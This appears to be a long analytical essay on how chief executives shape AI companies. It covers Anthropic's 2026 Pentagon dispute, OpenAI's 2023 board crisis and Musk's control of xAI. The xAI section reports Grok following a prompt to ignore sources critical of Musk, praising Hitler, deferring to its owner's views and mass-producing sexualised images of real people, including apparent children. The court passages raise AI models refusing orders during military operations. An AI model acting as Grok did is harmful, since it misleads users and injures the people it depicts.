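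If Parnell was right, the two sides were fighting over a rule that would have changed almost nothing the military did. Anthropic could not have enforced the rule, because its limits existed only in the contract and it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch the model off. Anthropic still refused to concede the contract terms. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would lead us to expect a company in this position to concede them, since it could do so without changing its practice.

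On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department or with any other agency. Hegseth also mentioned the opposite approach of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

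The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3, under a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

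As a customer alone, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. The threat to other military suppliers was much more serious for Anthropic, which told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Amodei knew the outline of this threat when he refused.

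### What the rivals accepted

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had agreed that month to all lawful uses of Grok, including on classified systems. Its parent company, SpaceX, launches military satellites and depends far more on the Pentagon than Anthropic does. Google had put Gemini on GenAI.mil in December 2025. Journalists reported in April 2026 that Google had also agreed to classified work for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included wording against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised weapons but gave Google no right to veto military decisions.

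Hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon and said it reflected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These were very close to Anthropic's two bans. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied mainly on existing law and OpenAI's technical safeguards to protect the principles. Within days, after an outcry, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers.

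In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. His criticism was fair for a contract that leaves the government to decide what is lawful, but the later wording addressed much of his criticism about surveillance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, was still trying to reach an agreement with him and emailed him on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that "we are very close here". So the companies' written terms may have differed less than the public quarrel suggested.

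### The courts disagree

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, which therefore sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to serve other agencies. Military contractors could still use Claude, though not in their work for the Pentagon.

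On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and had offered no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with a model once the Pentagon was running it. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any supplier it liked.

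Four weeks later, the Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had similarly criticised Lin, arguing that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

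That concern makes sense for a model that refuses orders, but is harder to apply to a ban that Anthropic could not enforce. As the government argued, Anthropic might train a future Claude to refuse orders. But any company could do the same with its model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the Washington ruling still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Anthropic and the government are on better terms outside this dispute. Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed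 the White House's voluntary safety accord along with its rivals.

### Amodei's own part

Lawsuits produce evidence about who did what inside a company, which studies of the CEO effect rarely have. Lin's account shows that Amodei personally exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Michael from December to March. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. He then gave a newspaper interview on the subject, attended the meeting with Hegseth and wrote the public refusal. Lin also mentions Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who was at the meeting, but none of the company's directors. This omission is weak evidence about the board's role, because neither side had much reason to raise board meetings in a case about the government's conduct.

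Pressure from customers doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal. After the measures, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with fears or doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors were worried too. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since, and the dispute made Claude better known to the public, but Amodei could hardly have counted on either in February, with the president's administration against him.

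Pressure from staff is harder to rule out. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If people at rival companies felt that strongly, many of Anthropic's own researchers probably did too, and Amodei might have lost some of them by giving in. This would be normative pressure, but it did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing, so it can't explain why Anthropic acted differently unless its staff cared much more.

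Staff may have influenced Anthropic's position on the two limits. The company told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and people who care about that purpose tend to apply there. But Amodei and his co-founders chose the purpose, so an explanation based on staff still depends partly on the founders.

OpenAI is the best available comparison. Like Anthropic, it was a young company that sold mainly to businesses and the public and had a similar Pentagon agreement, and Anthropic's founders had once worked there. Under pressure from the same official in the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, accepted wording that Amodei would not. Upper echelons theory predicts that kind of difference. But Altman signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and he stood to gain the business Anthropic was losing, so the two men did not face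 quite the same choice.

Amodei's influence may be clearer in how Anthropic refused than in the refusal itself. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon had included the limits for about two years, during which the company passed security vetting and received only praise for Claude's performance. Lin found no sign of official distrust until the argument became public. To justify the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and Amodei's public statements. On Lin's reading, a leader who had refused quietly might have lost only one small contract. The government maintains that it would have judged the risk the same way without the publicity, and the appeals court in Washington also saw no retaliation.

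Anthropic also conformed a great deal, giving up most of its restrictions before it refused to drop the last two, which are narrow. Krishan reports that after a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed around 120 girls, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that a role in the strike "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. In 2023 few people would have expected the most safety-minded of the leading companies to take that position. Field-wide pressures brought all these companies into military work, and Amodei plausibly affected how far Anthropic went.

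### The summer of 2026

On June 12, days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter cited national security powers and demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The demand covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer within hours. This was the surest way to comply, because a company that sells software online rarely knows its users' nationalities.

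Anthropic complied with the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 but disagreed with it. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company called the order a possible "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but thought it should do so through a process set out in law. Because the government did not publish the order, outsiders could not easily judge its legal basis.

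Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and Altman agreed. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that he told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer and that the company did not prefer this as a long-term arrangement. OpenAI said publicly that such vetting should not become the default, because it kept advanced tools from the people who defend computer systems. Trump had signed an order that month asking companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary 30-day review, but officials had not yet worked out the details.

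The two companies acted similarly and made similar complaints, but probably not mainly through imitation. Officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the models they had just restricted, and they made similar demands of both companies.

The legal position explains much of the contrast with February. Anthropic was free to turn down a contract term, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but the company had to obey an export control order. OpenAI received only a request, but Altman had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market, and he could have expected a similar order if he had refused.

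The demands in June were also easier for both leaders to accept. Altman and Amodei had said for years that some models might be too dangerous to release freely, and in April Anthropic had voluntarily limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations. They lost sales by complying but did not have to give up a principle. When a demand matches what leaders already believe, it is hard to tell whether they complied because of the belief or the pressure. The Pentagon's demand, by contrast, conflicted with what at least Amodei believed.

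Competition also worked differently. In February, each rival could win business by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. In June, OpenAI would have gained a large advantage by releasing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's best models were unavailable, and the government's request took most of that advantage away. A restriction on release also leaves less room for interpretation than a contract does. Altman could look for contract wording that satisfied the Pentagon and still mentioned his principles, but wording could not change whether customers had access to GPT-5.6.

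The legal difference probably mattered most. Hegseth could have removed it by using the Defense Production Act, as he threatened to, because Amodei would then have faced a legal order in February too. Judging by what Anthropic did in June, Amodei would probably have obeyed the order while objecting in public, and might have challenged it in court.

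## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

Estimates of the CEO effect depend on changes of leader. Anthropic has never had one, so nobody can know how it would have answered the Pentagon under a different chief executive. Demis Hassabis has run DeepMind since he co-founded it. The best example among the leading AI companies is OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed four days later to take him back. Two other people served as chief executive in between.

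### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had this power by design. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its independent directors held no shares, so they could put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

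On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman. Sutskever told him on a video call the next day. In the announcement from OpenAI (2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.

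Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision, and Altman returned to the office to negotiate. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them.

On Monday the staff circulated a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and apologised for his part in the firing. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and some investors were considering legal action.

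The other directors held out for one more day. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reports that late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, and the other members were the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published on November 29, Altman said that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

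### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had the right to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

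Toner gave examples two months later. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews, traces a similar complaint to 2019. As 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) recounts, some members of Dario Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, thought Microsoft's first investment had given Microsoft wider access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

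Most of the participants testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit mission. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board.

The testimony showed that the board's case came from a 52-page memo Sutskever had given the directors, much of it reportedly based on material from Murati (Field, 2026). Murati affirmed that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her, but said she had wanted him to stay (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice.

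Toner's account and WilmerHale's are compatible, because directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous. But the firing is a poor test of whether a more cautious leader produces a more cautious company, because the board mainly wanted a chief executive it could believe. Its first choice of replacement was the executive who already ran OpenAI's research, product and safety work.

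### Altman or the money

The staff's reaction is the best evidence in this episode for upper echelons theory, since almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Three senior researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so at least some people were willing to take a risk for him.

The 747 signatures are weaker evidence of support for Altman than they seem. Microsoft's offer had made quitting much safer, and nobody had to carry out the threat. Once several hundred people had signed, a missing name would have stood out, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt.

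The rival explanation is that OpenAI depended so heavily on outside money that coercive pressure kept its board from changing course, whoever was in charge. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, testified that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer". Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion and supplied the computers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had complained to colleagues in 2022 that it made no sense to spend so much "and not have control of destiny", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

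The directors were unusual because they could accept the company's collapse. Toner argued that even this might "align with the mission", Fortune (2023) reports. Staff, investors and Microsoft had a great deal to lose, and although they had no votes on the board, together they could make its decisions unworkable.

But Microsoft's leverage depended partly on Altman. Nadella testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. If OpenAI's staff had not been willing to follow Altman, Microsoft would have gained a few executives and OpenAI would have remained largely intact.

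Shear's appointment gives some idea of how much Altman mattered. If employees had cared only about their shares, they might have accepted any chief executive who kept the business growing. Shear said publicly that he supported selling OpenAI's products, yet nearly all employees signed the letter. That suggests loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, although employees may also have doubted that investors would complete the share sale under anyone else.

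The board also handled the firing badly, which neither theory predicts. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation. Sutskever criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and relying on poor legal advice, and WilmerHale found that the board had acted without warning the people most affected. If the directors had published their evidence on the day of the firing, they might have divided the staff, although employees with shares to sell might not have judged it impartially.

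Altman was formally much easier to remove than Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, but the events of November 2023 suggest that the difference is smaller in practice. A leader whom staff and investors will follow elsewhere has some protection from the board, and therefore more managerial discretion than the ownership structure implies.

### The interim chief executives

Murati and Shear each served as interim chief executive for about two days, and both helped Altman return. Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman over 14 hours and told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. He wrote afterwards that he was "deeply pleased" with the result, and Altman praised his dedication to AI safety.

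The conduct of Murati and Shear shows how hard it was to defend the firing once most of the company had turned against it. It does not prove that anyone in the job would have had to act as they did, and it reveals very little about how either would have run OpenAI. They had only a weekend and two working days, whereas the absences in the Danish study of CEOs in hospital probably lasted weeks. Neither had time to cancel a product, move a budget or change a safety rule.

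Toner thought Murati could have changed the outcome. She testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told employees that her complaints had helped persuade the board, fewer of them might have signed. Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Murati was also more consistent than she seemed, because in 2022 she had given Altman a written list of complaints in which she asked him to manage better, not to leave. But if Toner is right, another member of the top team was decisive, which fits Hambrick and Mason's original theory better than a focus on the chief executive does.

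According to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*, Sutskever confirmed in court that the remaining directors had met Anthropic to discuss a merger. Amodei turned it down. A merger would have been a much better test than Altman's removal and return of whether leaders shape a company's behavior, because it might have put OpenAI's staff and products under leaders who had left the company over disagreements about how to run it.

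### A more conventional board

The crisis changed the board far more than the management. Microsoft's executives discussed 14 possible directors, according to WIRED. They vetoed at least two, and one of the others later joined the board, although Nadella described their input as suggestions. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, in a text thread that included Altman.

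In March 2024 Altman regained his seat on the board, which also added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board adopted governance guidelines, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest, a whistleblower hotline and more committees, all of which large American companies generally have. Institutional isomorphism explains these changes well, because after an unusual board had caused a crisis, OpenAI replaced it with a kind that investors and regulators would recognise.

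The new rules only partly kept Altman out of a 2024 deal with Reddit, a website in which he holds a stake. Taylor testified that Altman had not taken part in approving the deal. But Altman did step in to calm the negotiations when they looked likely to end in a lawsuit.

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which is also Anthropic's legal form. The directors of such a company must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. By May 2026 the nonprofit and the company had the same directors, except that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the nonprofit's board. The directors of 2023 could consider letting the company collapse partly because they had no stake in it. Their successors would find that harder because nearly all of them are also responsible for the company.

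### Safety work before and after

OpenAI lost many of its safety and research leaders after Altman returned. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the superalignment team he had helped lead, which worked on the safety of future models. *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Murati and two research leaders announced their departures in September 2024. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that another senior safety and policy executive was due to leave in July 2026, after several former colleagues had moved to Anthropic. Fortune describes a court brief in which twelve former employees accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

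But OpenAI also published its first safety framework within weeks of Altman's return, although it later loosened it. Departures are a poor measure of safety work because a company can replace the people who leave and reassign a disbanded team's work. The money and computing power devoted to safety before and after the crisis would be a much better measure, but OpenAI doesn't regularly publish those figures.

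The larger problem is that Altman was chief executive in both periods, so comparing them measures the effect of a failed attempt to remove him and of the new board that followed.

OpenAI was also becoming more commercial well before the firing. In her 2022 complaints, Murati described $100 million in revenue as the company's top goal and quoted Altman's view that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". In early 2023 Nadella urged Altman to start selling ChatGPT subscriptions, telling him "sooner is best". OpenAI might have moved resources from long-term safety research to products even if the board had never acted.

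A comparison with Anthropic gives another reason for caution. Anthropic did not fire its chief executive in November 2023, but it later dropped its pledge to pause. If a researcher assigned it a fake firing that month, like the placebos in the Hungarian study, its safety policy would also appear to weaken afterwards. It is still plausible that some safety researchers left OpenAI because the failed firing persuaded them that nobody could restrain Altman, but so far the evidence is mostly the timing of their departures.

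### Other changes of leader

The table adds the closest comparisons, including a chip supplier and a change just below the chief executive.

| Date | Company | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI | Musk leaves and Altman takes over | A for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft |
| March 2024 | Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman leaves for Microsoft with most of the staff | A new chief executive turns to business customers |
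| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Simo, by then second in command, steps down | Brockman takes over daily operations |
| November 2026 | Nvidia | Jensen Huang resigns | The finance chief takes over while the board looks for a successor |

OpenAI would probably have sought private capital under either Musk or Altman, so the change in 2018 may owe less to a new leader than it appears to. Sutskever testified that Musk had not objected to a for-profit structure and had wanted control and a majority of the economic interests, according to The Mendocino Voice. Under Musk, though, control of the company and the investor it depended on might have been very different.

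Inflection was a start-up that trained its own large models. During OpenAI's crisis, Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, invited OpenAI's researchers to "come run with us". Four months later, Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff, having made a similar offer to OpenAI's staff during the crisis. Inflection then stopped competing to build the most capable models, but a company that had lost most of its researchers would have struggled to continue under any leader.

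Simo moved to a part-time advisory role because of a chronic illness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*). A departure due to illness is usually a better test of an executive's influence than a firing, but other senior executives left at around the same time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so Brockman's larger role can't be attributed to her absence alone. Altman remained chief executive.

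Nvidia supplies chips to frontier AI companies, so Huang's departure after 33 years could affect the whole field. The company gave no reason for the departure, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the board wanted a change of strategy.

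## xAI under Elon Musk

Nobody can dismiss Elon Musk from xAI, whereas OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, even though the dismissal did not last. If a leader's values determine what an AI company does, their influence should be easiest to see at xAI.

### Who can overrule Musk

Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would hold about 82.3% of the votes after the company's stock market listing if the banks bought all the extra shares on offer. They did so in June 2026. His special shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board on their own. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, complained to SpaceX that buyers of ordinary shares would have "little or no voice".

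Musk also put the group together through deals in which he controlled both the buyer and the seller. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX later bought xAI. The AI business has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it is still widely known as xAI.

Eleven co-founders started xAI with Musk, and all had reportedly left by March 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). They included Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, and Guodong Zhang, who oversaw image generation. Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports.

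These departures alone are weak evidence about safety. One co-founder left because of his health and another to start an investment firm, and Fortune (2026) found the reasons for the others unclear. Former employees told The Verge that many people disliked Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. But The Decoder, which summarised those interviews, reported that staff were also frustrated at always chasing rivals, and that several people who left were using money from the SpaceX merger to start companies.

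The turnover helps separate Musk's influence from that of his first team. SpaceX's filing to go public still listed Grok's "Spicy" mode for sexual images as a business risk after all eleven co-founders had left. That points to Musk's influence, though a company may also keep a feature because it brings in users.

### What Musk has said about the danger

Musk warned about AI long before he founded xAI. In 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. He co-founded OpenAI that year partly because he feared what Google might do with the technology. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20%.

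In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI as a company about two weeks earlier. That May, the Center for AI Safety's statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among the first to sign it. Musk was not among them, although the center had invited him. His absence probably means little, because he had been making the same point for years and the center's director soon became an adviser to xAI.

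A simple reading of upper echelons theory predicts that an AI company controlled by Musk would be among the most cautious.

### A late safety framework

The draft framework that xAI published in February 2025 applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model. Under the final version, xAI could release a model if it lied in less than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure.

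There is no public evidence that Musk chose that threshold or held up the document. A shortage of staff could explain the delay. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Musk had the power to enlarge the team, but its small size could reflect neglect rather than a decision against its work.

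Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns and that his work on guardrails made him a target for its leadership, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026) reports that Kim had worried Grok might stir up discrimination and help people get information about weapons of mass destruction. These are one side's claims in the lawsuit.

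### Grok's answers in 2025

Grok's behavior embarrassed xAI several times that year. Most of the incidents involved Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types anything.

| Date | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | Evidence about Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Followed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI added it | The engineering chief denied that Musk was involved |
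| May | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone changed the prompt without permission | Musk has made similar claims, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change |
| July | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | New instructions led it to echo extremist posts | Musk had complained publicly about its politics and promised a fix |
| July | Looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions | The model inferred that it should agree with its maker | No known order |

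In the February case, Fortune (2025) quotes the engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, saying that "Elon was not involved at any point". Babuschkin had an obvious reason to protect his employer, but xAI did withdraw the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

The evidence of Musk's influence is strongest for the first July incident, in which Grok praised Hitler. In June Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI then instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This was the kind of change Musk had asked for, though he presumably didn't want Grok to praise Hitler, and nobody has shown that he approved the wording. xAI apologised and removed the instructions.

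The last incident shows how a leader can affect a product without deciding anything. Grok seems to have inferred whose views xAI would want it to share. Employees can make similar inferences, so a study that looks only for Musk's orders will probably understate his influence.

### The sexualised images

xAI added image editing to X in December 2025, which let anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph, including one of a stranger. Users asked it to put real women into transparent bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. That is about three images a second.

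The company had been moving towards sexual content since spring 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the company had asked staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver about disturbing material. It had also dropped its earlier practice of skipping sexual content, which was meant to keep the model from learning to produce it. One worker estimated that Grok already complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal images of children. Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, as the editing tools were being introduced.

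Musk was there for much of this. After leaving his government job in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. Two people told the Post that in meeting after meeting he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. But the waiver went out a few weeks before he officially left the government, so his return can't fully explain this unless he was already giving instructions from Washington.

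The evidence that Musk opposed safeguards specifically is weaker. One source told CNN he had pushed back against guardrails for Grok, and an insider quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* said he was "really unhappy" about limits on explicit images. These two sources could be the same person. A former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Ashley St. Clair, whom Grok users had targeted, said he used to show her messages telling engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", but she is in a custody dispute with him.

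No public document shows that Musk ordered the release of the editing tool without safeguards or rejected a specific warning about it. But the accounts agree with one another and with his conduct, since he posted about Grok's rise in the app rankings while the criticism was growing. He probably set the priorities that led to the scandal, but it is less certain that he knew how bad the result would be. He said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

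New Mexico's lawsuit may produce better evidence. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026) reports that the state sued Musk personally, along with his companies, on December 1, 2026. The complaint alleges that employees, testers and users warned both xAI and Musk (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). Virginia and Oregon had sued the companies a week earlier. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) notes that those suits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence so far. Virginia does cite xAI's published prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" need not mean underage.

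### Where xAI gave way

xAI retreated in steps. It kept silent for several days, and then X's safety account blamed users and threatened to suspend them. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) found no apology for what Grok could do. Next the company restricted image generation to paying customers, which critics called charging for abuse. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

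On January 14, xAI stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to all users, including paying ones, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI also promised to block the creation of such images wherever they were illegal. The Post's reporters found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. More than 30 American attorneys general wrote on January 23 to demand further action, and xAI began advertising for more safety staff.

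This is coercive pressure, and xAI had a lot to lose by resisting it. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned prospective investors in April that it might lose access to some markets because of the investigations. Normative pressure had much less effect. Most large AI companies already strictly limited the editing of pictures of real people, and xAI's staff knew this, but the company did not adopt similar limits until governments intervened.

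Musk said that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the laws of each country or state. A company that follows this rule will conform only as far as the law requires and will behave differently where laws differ. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code fits this pattern. The company says that it acted promptly whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on its services.

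### Why the warnings did not predict the conduct

Musk seems to have a strong influence on xAI, but the company did nearly the opposite of what one would expect from his best-known belief about AI. Defenders of upper echelons theory can answer this in several ways.

They can point to Musk's other values. He has campaigned against censorship and "woke" AI for years, and he connects this with safety. When he was planning xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be unlikely to destroy humanity because it would find people interesting. He also argued that training AI to be politically correct was dangerous. On that view, removing political guardrails makes Grok safer. This explains the July prompt fairly well but not the image tool, since making fake nude pictures of real women has nothing to do with seeking the truth.

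Fear of AI can also be a reason to race. Someone who expects a rival to build a dangerous system may decide to build one first, which is roughly why Musk helped to start OpenAI. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he was still arguing that his company had to build powerful AI before others, though Landymore could make no sense of the reason he gave. But racing can only excuse skipping safety work that slows a company down, and generating images that undressed strangers did not help xAI build a more powerful model.

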